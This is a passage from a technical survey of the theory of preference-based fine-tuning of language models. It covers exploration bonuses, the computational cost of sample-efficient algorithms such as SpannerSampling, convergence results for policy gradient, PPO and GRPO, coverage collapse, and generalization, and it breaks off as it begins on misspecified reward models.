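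| SE-POPO, 2025 | AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length (%) | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| SE-POPO, 2025 | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

Before preference training, the model in the XPO experiment scored 9.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.4% on Arena-Hard. Most of the improvement therefore came from online training itself, and the bonus added about two points. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead on either chat benchmark. The 2025 conference version of their paper omits the experiments.

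The experiment also departed from the theorem's algorithm. Both answers came from the current policy, although Xie and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration when β is small. They used a β of 0.1 and reduced the bonus each iteration, setting it to zero in the third. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the theorem's sampling rule helps.

SE-POPO came first on all four measures in its experiment, but it beat iterative DPO by only about one percentage point on tests scored by the training judge. Chen and colleagues consider these tests the most realistic, because a developer would normally train and evaluate a model on the same people's preferences. SE-POPO's lead was larger on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different model as the judge. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, iterative DPO on three and XPO on two. Both exploration bonuses also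 made answers about 4% longer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lowering the log-probability of earlier answers, which a model can do by writing more.

They also tested the choice of opponent using iterative DPO without a bonus. When both answers came from the current policy, the model beat its starting point 87.0% of the time after two iterations and 91.2% after three. When one of the two came from the reference policy, the figures were 86.8% and 89.4%. The slower progress in the third iteration would be consistent with reference answers having become too easy to beat, but the final 1.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues reported.

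## Can the methods with the best bounds be run on a language model?

A method that needs few human comparisons may still need far too much computation. A language model can write many answers in the time a person takes to compare two, so a comparison costs much more than a generated answer. If one comparison costs as much as 10,000 answers, a method that saves 1,000 comparisons is cheaper overall when it needs fewer than ten million extra answers. A method that needs 10²⁰ extra answers is impossible to run in practice.

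### Searching everything that fits the data

The 2022 algorithm of Chen and colleagues has nearly optimal regret for linear classes, but its bound is in terms of the number of rounds and leaves out the computation each round takes. To find out which policies could still be the best, the algorithm has to compare every policy with every other in each round. It also has to measure the uncertainty about every pair of trajectories by finding, among all preference functions that fit the data, the two that disagree most about that pair.

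With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of only 20 fragments. For a single prompt, each answer corresponds to a policy that always gives it, so a computer would need to make about 10¹⁸⁸ comparisons to check every such policy against every other. With ten prompts, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ policies that give one fixed answer to each prompt.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. They say this is because people judge whole trajectories, and those judgments may depend on everything that happened along the way. The learner therefore can't build up the best policy one step at a time the way ordinary reinforcement learning does.

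### Counting samples

Foster and colleagues asked how much computation a learner needs if it can find answers only by sampling them from a model. They studied *linear softmax policies*, which have the form

π_θ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β) / Z_θ(x).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d features of the answer, θ is a list of d adjustable weights, and θ·φ is the weighted sum. The formula is the usual one for the optimal policy, with a linear function as the reward. Foster and colleagues have in mind a language model in which training changes only the last layer.

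The learner gets its answers from a *sampling oracle*, which comes in two versions. With the weak oracle, the learner submits a prompt and receives one answer from the reference policy, along with the answer's features. With the strong oracle, it can also choose the weights θ and receive an answer from π_θ. In both cases, the learner gets an answer's features only after drawing it.

The analysis counts calls to the oracle separately from *labels*, the answers whose reward the learner asks for. Running time is at least the number of calls, because each call takes at least one step. Online DPO labels every answer it draws, so its two counts are equal, but another learner could draw a million answers and request labels for only ten.

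### A rare answer has to turn up first

Foster and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible answers may need on the order of

min{C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)}

oracle calls, where C is the coverage coefficient. If there are at least 1/β³ features, the last term drops out. What remains is essentially min{C, e^(R_max/β)}, the same quantity that limits how few labels online DPO can need. For samples, however, it applies to every algorithm in this framework, even one that needs very few labels and can use the strong oracle.

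The proof uses a problem with a single prompt and one good answer that is hard to find. The reference policy almost always gives a useless answer, which has a reward of 0 and all features equal to zero. Very rarely, it gives the good answer, which has a reward of 1 and features that point in a random direction. The learner learns nothing about that direction from the useless answer, so it can either keep drawing until it gets the good one or guess a θ that happens to point the right way.

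Suppose the reference policy gives the good answer once in a million times, and β = 0.02. The optimal policy gives it practically every time, and the reference policy is 0.72 below the optimum, so the learner has to find this answer. A million draws from the reference policy have a 63% chance of including it. But a handful of labels is enough, because the learner can recognize the useless answer from its features and skip it.

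Guessing hardly helps. With 4,096 features, a guessed θ raises the average chance of drawing the good answer from one in a million to at most 1.4 in a million. (The general theorem is much weaker here. Its last term is only about 2 for these values, and it takes about 69,000 features to reach a million.)

The term with 1/β in the exponent covers cases in which finding the good answer gains little. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give the same one-in-a-million answer only about 2% of the time, because the KL penalty outweighs most of the benefit. The reference policy is then only 0.002 below the optimum.

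The theorem is about numerical rewards, but comparisons can't make this problem easier, because a learner that sees the exact rewards of two answers could generate a Bradley–Terry comparison from them by itself.

### Drawing many answers and labeling few

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sample count grows in proportion to coverage while its label count doesn't depend on coverage at all. It needs only the weak oracle. In its first phase, it builds a *spanner*, a small set of labeled pairs whose features cover the directions that matter:

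1. Take a new prompt and draw a pair of answers from the reference policy.
2. Subtract one answer's features from the other's, and compute how novel this difference is compared with the pairs in the spanner.
3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold ν, label both answers, add the pair to the spanner and move on to the next prompt.
4. Otherwise discard the pair without labeling it and draw another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

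The novelty of a feature difference v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is a small multiple of the identity matrix plus the sum of wwᵀ over all earlier differences w. Suppose there are two features, the multiple is 1, and the spanner contains 99 pairs that differ by (1, 0). Another such pair has a novelty of 0.1, while a pair that differs by (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the learner would discard the first pair and label the second.

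In general, each direction takes about 1/ν² pairs before it stops being novel, so the spanner needs about d/ν² pairs in total, however many answers the learner draws. More attempts per prompt make the spanner more likely to cover rare but good answers, and they require only more computation.

The second phase improves the estimate for the answers that the learned policy gives. Each round works like this:

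1. Fit θ to all labels by least squares, so that θ predicts the difference in reward within each pair.
2. Take a new prompt and draw a comparison answer y′ from the reference policy.
3. Estimate how much better than y′ any other answer y would be. If the difference in their features is more novel than ν, set this estimate to zero.
4. Draw an answer from the softmax policy for these estimates, label it and y′, and add them to the data.

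The algorithm returns one of the policies from the second phase, chosen at random.

Setting some estimates to zero, which Foster and colleagues call *truncation*, makes step 4 possible. At β = 0.02, overestimating a reward by 0.5 multiplies the answer's exponential weight by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. The policy could then favor answers that the reference policy almost never gives, and the learner could not draw them. The threshold ν is small enough that the remaining estimates are very likely off by no more than β, which changes the weight by at most a factor of e. For most prompts, the learned policy is therefore not much harder to sample from than the optimal one.

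The algorithm samples from this distribution by *rejection sampling*. It draws answers from the reference policy and accepts each with probability proportional to its exponential weight, stopping once it accepts one. Each accepted answer takes on the order of C draws, up to a logarithmic factor.

The policy that SpannerSampling returns has an expected gap of at most ε, with the costs below. The formulas omit constants and logarithms.

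- Labels: R_max²·d² / (β·min{ε, β})
- Prompts: R_max⁴·d² / (β³·ε)
- Samples: C·(R_max²/β²)·(number of labels)²

The label count depends on whether the second phase is needed. The gap is at most the average squared error divided by β, so once the first phase has reduced errors on familiar answers to at most β, the gap is about β. If that gap is small enough, the count has no further factor of 1/ε. For a smaller ε, the second phase brings the count to 1/(β·ε), the faster rate that the KL penalty makes possible.

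Here are the costs for R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.02, with all constants and logarithms set to one:

| Features d | Coverage C | Labels | Prompts | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 625 million | 1.6 · 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 1 million | 250,000 | 625 million | 1.6 · 10²⁰ |
| 4,096 | 1 million | 42 billion | 1.0 · 10¹⁴ | 4.4 · 10³⁰ |

From the first row to the second, coverage gets a thousand times worse, but the number of labels stays the same. A data center generating a billion answers per second would still need about 5,000 years for the second row. The algorithm is efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial in d, C, 1/β and 1/ε. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better polynomial is possible.

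Each answer from the finished policy also takes a lot of computation, because the policy works by filtering answers drawn from the reference model. If C is a million and the second phase has 10,000 rounds, each answer takes between 2.5 and 5 billion draws under the algorithm's explicit constants. A developer could train an ordinary language model to imitate the filtered answers, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

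When SpannerSampling uses human comparisons instead of numerical rewards, it fits θ by maximum likelihood, and the number of labels it needs grows by a factor of e^(R_max). It therefore doesn't solve the problem of wide reward ranges that motivated SE-POPO.

### Why a better training loss is not enough

XPO needs neither a list of all answers nor a filter, but its loss is hard to minimize. With linear softmax policies, the DPO part of the loss is convex in θ and would be easy to minimize alone. But the bonus contains the log-probabilities of single answers, which include the term −log Z_θ(x). This term is concave in θ and can create many local minima.

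Foster and colleagues show that no change to the loss can fully solve this problem. They call exploration *proper* if every labeled answer is drawn from some policy π_θ in the learner's class. The learner may choose θ in any way, but it can't draw many answers and label only the most novel one. Online DPO, XPO and VPO explore properly, but SpannerSampling does not, because it discards most of its draws and uses truncated estimates.

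Their theorem relies on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. This widely believed but unproven assumption implies that solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially long in the number of variables, even for algorithms that use random choices. If it holds, no proper method can guarantee both of the following for all linear softmax problems:

- a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ
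- a number of samples and a running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ

SpannerSampling meets both conditions. The second condition allows a factor of e^(1/β), which is at least as large as the coverage coefficient when R_max = 1. Proper methods therefore fail even when they are allowed enough computation to find any good answer by chance.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle has many clauses, each requiring certain variables to be true and others to be false, and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes an answer, and the best solution becomes the hidden weights θ⋆. There is also a null answer, whose label carries no information. A policy π_θ gives the null answer almost every time unless θ corresponds to a good solution. A proper learner must therefore either solve the puzzle before it can collect useful labels, or rely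 on luck and label a huge number of null answers. SpannerSampling also draws null answers, but it discards them without labeling them.

This worst-case result shows that there is no fast, general way to minimize XPO's loss, at least for linear softmax policies. Ordinary gradient descent may still work well on the problems developers have in practice. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether training could produce a different kind of policy that explores efficiently without a filter.

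### Exploring one fragment at a time

A one-in-a-million answer can be easier to find if it is rare because it requires many small choices. Suppose an answer has 20 fragments, and the reference policy gives each correct next fragment a probability of one half. The whole answer then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A learner that could tell after each fragment whether it was correct would need about two draws per fragment, or about 40 in total.

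Foster and colleagues capture this with *token-level coverage*, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for any next fragment to the reference policy's. It is 2 in this example, while coverage for whole answers is about a million. Their second algorithm, MTSS, starts at the last position and works backwards. At each position it builds a spanner from beginnings of answers and fits a policy for the next fragment. MTSS needs to restart generation from any earlier point in a text, which is easy with a language model. The number of labels it needs is polynomial in the number of features, the length of the answer and 1/ε, and the number of samples is polynomial in these and token-level coverage.

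This requires the stronger assumption that the optimal policy chooses each next fragment by a linear softmax rule. A linear reward doesn't guarantee this, because the best next fragment depends on everything that could come after it, and averaging over those continuations usually gives a function that isn't linear in the features. SpannerSampling doesn't need this assumption, but its label bound grows by a factor of H² if each of H positions has its own weights.

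Token-level coverage also remains poor if an answer depends on a single unlikely word. If the reference policy gives that word a probability of one in a million where the optimal policy nearly always uses it, working fragment by fragment doesn't help. Foster and colleagues consider the result a proof of concept because its polynomials are much larger than SpannerSampling's.

The bounds don't depend on the size of the vocabulary, so a "fragment" can also be a longer unit, such as one lemma of a mathematical proof.

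### From fixed features to deep networks

Training a real language model changes its features as well as its last layer. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning sometimes behaves as if the features were fixed. But that approximation has one feature for each weight of the network, so d is in the billions, and a label bound proportional to d² is useless. They expect that SpannerSampling could be extended to classes with a small eluder dimension, but they don't know how to do so for realistic networks.

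The lower bound doesn't transfer directly either, because developers can see the exact probability of any answer as well as samples and features. In the example with one hidden answer, the probability of the useless answer under π_θ depends slightly on how well θ matches the hidden direction. A learner could therefore reconstruct that direction by changing one weight at a time, using about d calls to the strong oracle instead of a million draws. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that lower bounds may be harder to prove when the learner sees probabilities.

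Other evidence suggests that a weak starting model limits later training. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, found that policy-gradient training can need exponentially many iterations to reduce the error below the base model's. They also compared the language model Qwen3-8B before and after its developers' post-training, which raised the probability of the correct answer on many questions but left it practically zero on the hardest ones.

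According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), good coverage at the start may not last, because training changes the policy that generates new answers. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by always sampling from the reference policy, but online DPO and PPO sample from the current one.

Drawing many answers and labeling few has worked in experiments. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version, RepExp, on mathematics and programming problems, with an automatic checker in place of human raters. For each problem, they drew a large pool of answers and summarized each one by averaging the model's internal features over the text and compressing them to 512 numbers. They then repeatedly selected the answer that was most novel compared with those already selected, and sent only these answers to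 the checker.

With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, the method made checking more than 50% more efficient than random selection on four of the five tasks. The benefit was largest on hard questions. Strong models almost always gained, while a model with half a billion parameters gained nothing or did worse. One explanation is that a weak model's features don't reliably show which answers are really different. As in the theory, the method needs fewer labels but no less computation, since the model still has to generate the whole pool of answers.

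The largest saving came from protein design, where random selection needed 240 candidates on average to find a plausible protein and RepExp needed 7. Tuyls and colleagues checked the candidates using a computer model's structure predictions, whereas real checking requires laboratory work.

Another version needs no pool and instead adds a novelty bonus to each possible next fragment while the model writes. On the 200 hardest solvable problems of one mathematics test, it solved fewer than ordinary sampling at small budgets, and more only beyond roughly 500 to 640 answers per problem. It also needed at least one extra pass through the network for each fragment.

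Tuyls and colleagues used RepExp in training by adding its novelty bonus to the reward in GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt. After training this way on mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model with 80 attempts per problem solved as many 2024 AIME problems as the same model trained with plain GRPO did with 256 attempts. This version of RepExp checks every answer it draws from the current policy, so it explores much like the proper methods, and SpannerSampling's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

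## What is proved about the training methods in common use?

Most of the regret theorems so far end each round with the exact best policy for the estimated reward. A real training run takes a limited number of gradient steps and stops somewhere short of it. Write π̂_t for the best policy under the estimate in round t, and π_t for the policy that training actually produces. The gap then splits into two parts:

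J(π⋆) − J(π_t) = [J(π⋆) − J(π̂_t)] + [J(π̂_t) − J(π_t)].

The regret theorems bound the first bracket. The second is the *optimization error*, which accumulates over the rounds. If it stays at 0.001 per round, it adds 10 to the regret after 10,000 rounds, about as much as log T. After a million rounds it adds 1,000, while log T is only 14. The regret stays logarithmic only if the optimization error in round t shrinks about as fast as 1/t.

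### One parameter per answer

The simplest case to study is a *tabular softmax policy*. Every answer y has its own parameter θ_y, and its probability is proportional to e^(θ_y). Suppose there is one prompt, the rewards are known, and there is no KL penalty. Gradient ascent with step size α then repeats

θ_y ← θ_y + α · π(y) · (r(y) − average reward of π).

The policy gradient gives more weight to answers that are better than average and less to the others. REINFORCE, the method that PPO and GRPO build on, estimates this gradient from sampled answers.

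Each change is proportional to the answer's current probability, so the probability of a good but rare answer rises very slowly. In the earlier problem with two answers whose rewards are 1 and 0.5, if the policy gives the better answer with probability 1 in 518, each component of the gradient has a size of 0.00096 and the expected reward is 0.499 below the maximum. If the policy gives the better answer 517 times in 518, the gradient is exactly the same size but the shortfall is only 0.00097, so a small gradient can occur whether the policy is close to optimal or far from it.

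Convergence proofs deal with this through an inequality of the form

gap ≤ c · (largest ratio of π⋆(y) to π(y)) · (length of the gradient),

as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* explains. A small gradient guarantees a small gap only if the current policy still gives the best answers often enough. For tabular softmax policies, theorists have used such inequalities to prove convergence to the global optimum, with rates. These results assume exact gradients, which means knowing the reward and probability of every answer, and a starting policy that gives every answer some probability.

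*Natural gradient ascent* removes the factor π(y) by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the policy, not the parameters. In the tabular case, it simply adds α · r(y) to every parameter. The table shows roughly how many steps each method takes to bring the gap down to 0.01 in the two-answer problem, with α = 0.2:

| Starting probability of the better answer | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
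|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 280 | 39 |
| 1 in 518 | 2,900 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 5 million | 177 |

For the ordinary gradient, the early phase takes a number of steps proportional to one over the starting probability, and the gap then falls like 1/t. For the natural gradient, the length of the early phase grows only with the logarithm of one over the starting probability, and the gap then falls exponentially.

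A KL penalty makes natural gradient ascent converge exponentially to the regularized optimum. With step size α and penalty coefficient β, each step multiplies the remaining error in log(π/π₀) by 1 − αβ, which is 0.9 for α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. If α = 1/β, one step reaches the optimum, because the update is then the explicit formula for the optimal policy. Ordinary gradient ascent also converges exponentially once it is close to the regularized optimum. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 0.5, the error near the optimum shrinks by about 4% per step. With β = 0.02, the worse answer is so unlikely at the optimum that the exponential phase starts too late to matter.

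Natural gradients are easy to compute only in the tabular setting. For a neural network, an exact natural gradient step involves a matrix with one row and one column per weight.

### Losing a good answer during training

Under the ordinary gradient, the probability of the best answer can fall while the average reward rises, so starting with a decent probability of that answer isn't enough. This can happen when the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, and another has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 50%, with the remaining 30% spread thinly over tens of thousands of answers with a reward of 0.

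Both good answers are better than average at first, but the second-best answer is more common, so its parameter grows faster. It takes over most of the probability, drawing from the useless answers and also from the best one. If we treat the small steps as a smooth curve, the best answer's probability falls to about 1 in 24,000 before it recovers. With α = 0.2, the best answer takes over only after more than four million steps. For most of that time, the average reward stays near 0.95 and training appears to have converged. Yet ten samples from the starting policy would have included the best answer 89% of the time.

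*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that gradient ascent can make the probability of an optimal answer exponentially small during training, which it calls *coverage collapse*. For any target gap ε up to 1/64, there is a one-prompt problem where the starting policy gives an optimal answer with probability at least 1/6, but gradient ascent with exact gradients and a step size of at most 1/5 passes through a policy where that probability is only about e^(−c/√ε), for some constant c. The number of steps needed to reach the target gap grows at least in proportion to the inverse of that smaller probability.

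The theorem holds with or without a KL penalty towards the starting policy π₀. The penalty effectively adds β · log(π₀(y)/π(y)) to the reward of an answer y that has become rarer. A final reward gap of ε requires β to be of order ε, and a penalty that weak does little until the answer has almost disappeared. With β = 0.001, an answer that has fallen to 1/5000 of its original probability gains less than 0.01 in reward.

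Sampling can make this worse. If a correct answer earns reward 1 and a wrong one 0, the REINFORCE gradient estimate is zero whenever a batch contains no correct answer.

Problems with many decisions in a row can be slower still. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, studied tabular problems with S states and a discount factor γ, which makes a reward k steps ahead count γ^k as much. With exact gradients and a favorable start, softmax policy gradient can take

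(1/α) · S^(2^(c/(1−γ)))

steps, where c is a positive constant. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so the count is doubly exponential in the horizon.

### Moving the reference policy

A strong penalty would prevent the collapse but would also keep the policy close to where it started. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* resolves this by moving the reference. Training first improves the policy under a strong penalty, then makes the improved policy the new reference, and repeats. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t stages is proportional to

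π₀(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β),

and its gap in expected reward is at most β · log(C)/t. Here C is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting policy's probability of giving an optimal answer. In the example above, C is 5. The probability of the best answer now rises at every stage, and a gap of 0.04 takes about 40 stages with β = 1.

The stages must be very accurate, though not exact. For T stages, the proof allows each one a KL divergence from its target of at most 1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)), which is about 6 · 10⁻⁸ when C = 5 and T = 100. If every stage meets this bound, the final gap is at most β · log(2C)/T, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the starting policy did.

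Moving the reference changes what the policy converges to. As t grows, exp(t · r/β) puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, so the penalty no longer keeps the final policy varied or close to π₀. The theorem therefore bounds the gap in plain reward. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, consider this concentration a flaw because the policy stops reflecting how strongly people prefer one answer to another. As with regularized regret, whether to move the reference depends on what the developer wants from the penalty.

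### What PPO and GRPO add to the gradient

PPO and GRPO modify REINFORCE in three ways.

The first is the *advantage*, which is the reward of an answer minus the reward expected for that prompt. Subtracting the expected reward leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate of it less noisy. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the expected reward from any point in the text. GRPO has no critic and instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

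The second is *reuse of samples*. Generating text is slow, so both methods take several gradient steps on each batch of answers. After the first step, the answers no longer come from the current policy. The methods correct for this by weighting each word fragment by w, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it.

The third is *clipping*, which limits how far the reused samples can push the policy. For an advantage A, the objective is

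min(w · A, clip(w) · A),

where clip(w) is w cut off at, say, 0.8 and 1.2. If A = 1 and w has already reached 1.3, the objective is flat and the sample has no further effect. If A = −1 and w = 1.3, the objective is −1.3 and still pulls the probability back down. So clipping removes the incentive to go further in the favored direction but not the incentive to undo a mistake.

### How far PPO's guarantees reach

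Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as gradient ascent with some extra, slightly wrong steps. The first step on a fresh batch follows the true gradient. They prove that the error of each later step is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the batch was generated. With exact gradients, M batches and K steps per batch, the smallest squared gradient length along the way is at most of order

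1/(α · M · K) + α² · K².

More steps per batch reduce the first term and increase the second, so reuse helps when the step size is smaller than it needs to be. This is common because nobody knows the ideal step size in advance. For sampled gradients with a well-chosen K, the bound falls as 1/√M down to a floor that depends on the batch size and the critic's error. Döring and colleagues assume that this error is bounded. Their version clips w on both sides regardless of the sign of A and has no KL penalty, and they describe their constants as huge.

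*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic's training in the analysis. This is harder because the policy learns from the critic's predictions while the policy that the critic evaluates keeps changing. The paper bounds the errors of both when the policy's step size is small enough compared with the critic's. With suitable step sizes, growing batches and a shrinking limit on how far the policy may move per batch, the average squared gradient length after T steps is of order T^(−2/5). If all constants were one, reaching an average of 0.0001 would take ten billion steps.

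The theorem also assumes that the critic can represent the true expected rewards and that the probability of every relevant action never falls below a fixed minimum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, that minimum can't exceed 1/50,000 if all fragments count as relevant actions. One error term contains the square of the minimum's inverse, which is then at least 2.5 billion, and only larger batches can offset it. Another term grows as the clipping range narrows, so tighter clipping doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee.

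Both results show only that PPO approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is close to zero. The long plateau at a reward of 0.95 in the earlier example would meet that condition.

Other papers claim global convergence for some versions of PPO. Su and colleagues list one from 2024 that fits a neural policy by regression to a mirror-descent update, which is related to the natural gradient step. Döring and colleagues mention another that assumes all probabilities stay away from zero, which rules out vanishing gradients.

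The resets in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* lead to global guarantees without that assumption. The policy is again a linear softmax. One simplified version of PPO uses resets and a KL penalty but no clipping. To reach a gap of ε in expected reward, it needs on the order of

C · B³ / ε³ gradient steps and C · B³ · d / ε³ samples,

up to logarithms, where B bounds the size of the reward and d is the number of features. With C = 5, B = 1, ε = 0.05 and constants set to one, this is 40,000 steps, and with 4,096 features it is about 160 million samples.

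A second version adds clipping and allows nonlinear policies. Its sample bound depends on C and ε in the same way, but the theorem assumes that training solves each stage almost exactly, because clipping makes the objective harder to optimize. The theorem also uses a clipping range of 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than 0.8 to 1.2. A method that fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward between pairs of answers achieves the same rate, and the number of samples it needs depends only logarithmically on d.

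All of these versions use numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Developers often take only one to four gradient steps per stage, and some omit the penalty, so their training runs don't meet the conditions of the theorems.

### What GRPO converges to

GRPO doesn't optimize the usual objective J, because it divides the centered rewards in each group by their standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives an equation that GRPO's stationary policies must satisfy. When a policy concentrates on one answer, the rewards in a group vary less, so dividing by their standard deviation gives the KL penalty less weight relative to the reward.

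*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies the case where each answer is either correct or wrong. If the current policy is correct with probability p, the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). If each iteration fully optimizes these advantages with a KL penalty of weight β towards the reference policy, the new odds of a correct answer are the reference odds times exp(1/(β · √(p(1 − p)))). Starting from p = 0.2 with β = 1, the success rate rises to 75%, then falls and settles at about 68%. Optimizing the ordinary regularized objective with the same β would give 40%.

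The theorem in that paper shows that such a limit always has a higher success rate than the reference policy. The iteration is guaranteed to converge to the limit only if it starts nearby and β is large enough. The result describes a sequence of completed optimizations, so it doesn't cover how many gradient steps each one takes.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes the gradient steps themselves. It assumes that the objective is smooth and satisfies the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, under which the gap is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient, so the analysis assumes that a small gradient means a small gap. In the two-answer problem with a starting probability of 1 in 518, this constant must be at least 270,000, and it grows without limit as the better answer becomes rarer.

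### When DPO's own samples improve its coverage

Online DPO can fail for a very long time if the starting policy almost never gives the better answer. Kim and colleagues analyze the case where each batch is large enough to overcome this problem. Their version fits each new policy only to the newest batch of comparisons and keeps the reference policy fixed.

In this analysis, a policy covers the optimal policy well if its answers vary at least as much as the optimal policy's in every direction of feature space. The error after each round depends on the coverage of the policy that generated the data. A smaller error brings the next policy closer to the optimum, which improves its coverage and makes the next batch of data more informative.

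A simplified version of their recursion shows the effect. Let r_k be the distance between the learned and the optimal parameters after round k. In the worst case, the coverage factor at distance r is e^(2r). Leaving out constants and logarithms, n comparisons per round give

r_(k+1)² = e^(2r_k) / n.

Here is the result for a starting distance of 3 and n = 200:

| Comparisons so far | Distance from the optimum | Coverage factor for the next batch |
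|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 200 | 1.42 | 17 |
| 400 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 0.095 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 0.078 | 1.2 |

If all comparisons came from the starting policy, the factor would stay at 403, and reaching a distance of 0.078 would take about 67,000 comparisons. But with fewer than about 45 comparisons per batch, even the first round would bring no improvement.

The full theorem has the same structure. Let R be the largest distance the policy class allows and C(R) the worst coverage factor within that distance. Once the batch size exceeds a multiple of C(R), the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. Up to logarithms and other factors, the total number of comparisons for an error of ε in the parameters is

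max(R²/ε², C(R) · log(R/ε)),

while offline learning can need C(R)/ε². With R = 10, C(R) = 1 million and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 million comparisons instead of 100 million. The exponential rate applies to rounds, since the number of comparisons still grows like 1/ε². The regularized gap is at most β · ε², however, so in terms of the gap this agrees with the fast rate that the KL penalty makes possible.

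The theorem requires Bradley–Terry preferences, an optimal policy within the class of linear softmax policies, and optimal answers that vary in every direction of feature space. It also assumes that β · R stays bounded, which roughly means bounded rewards. The constants are large. With ten features, β = 0.02 and R = 50, the explicit bound requires batches more than a million times as large as the coverage factor.

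Each round must also end with the exact minimizer of the DPO loss, which is realistic for linear softmax policies because their DPO loss is convex. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* warns that online DPO is prone to coverage collapse because it keeps a fixed reference. But the paper bases this warning on a similarity between objectives, and its lower bound is for gradient ascent on expected reward. A learner that fits each large batch completely produces a different sequence of policies from one that samples again after every gradient step.

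Kim and colleagues also remove the dependence on coverage by drawing half of the data from a distribution that spreads the answers as evenly as possible over feature space. Two rounds and about d · R²/ε² comparisons in total are then enough. Computing this distribution means solving an optimization problem over all answers to every prompt, which isn't feasible for text.

### From training prompts to new ones

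A policy can also do well on the prompts in its training set and worse on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) analyze this with *algorithmic stability* in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They replace one of the n training prompts and ask how much the objective value of the trained policy can change on any prompt. If the change is always small, the policy can't depend heavily on particular prompts, and its performance on new prompts must be close to its performance on the training prompts.

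The setting is again a linear reward with a softmax policy and a KL penalty. The main assumption, *feature coverage*, is that the training prompts span nearly all directions in which the features of any answer can point, and that the part outside this span shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Then the suboptimality gap at any stationary point of the training objective is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms and with no explicit dependence on the number of features.

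For policies that haven't reached a stationary point, Li and colleagues add an optimization term. After T steps, the gap is of order

- n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4) for gradient ascent on all prompts at once
- n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/8) for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt per step.

With 10,000 prompts, gradient ascent needs on the order of 10⁸ steps to make the second term as small as the first, and stochastic ascent needs on the order of 10¹⁶. Both results apply to the step with the smallest gradient, which may not be the last one.

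With rewards rescaled so that β = 1, the gradient equals V(θ) · (θ⋆ − θ), where θ⋆ are the true parameters and V(θ) is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over prompts. Stationary points are harmless here because the gradient is zero only if the policy is right in every direction that the training prompts cover. But the gradient can be tiny far from θ⋆ if the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, because V(θ) is then close to zero. The constants in the bounds contain the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of V, so they become very large in this case.

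The analysis assumes that training has access to the true rewards, so n counts prompts, not human comparisons. It can't replace the statistical part of a regret bound, but its rates indicate how many gradient steps the optimization part might take. At a rate of T^(−1/4), reducing the optimization error to 1/t takes about t⁴ steps, or a trillion in round 1,000.

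## What remains of a guarantee when the reward model is wrong?

A reward model can be nearly right on average and still produce a policy that is far worse than the reference policy training started from. In an example with a single prompt and β = 0.1, one bad answer has a true reward of −1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives the bad answer one time in a thousand. The fitted reward model rates the other answers correctly but gives the bad answer +1. Under the reference policy, the reward model's mean squared error is only 0.001 · 2² = 0.004.

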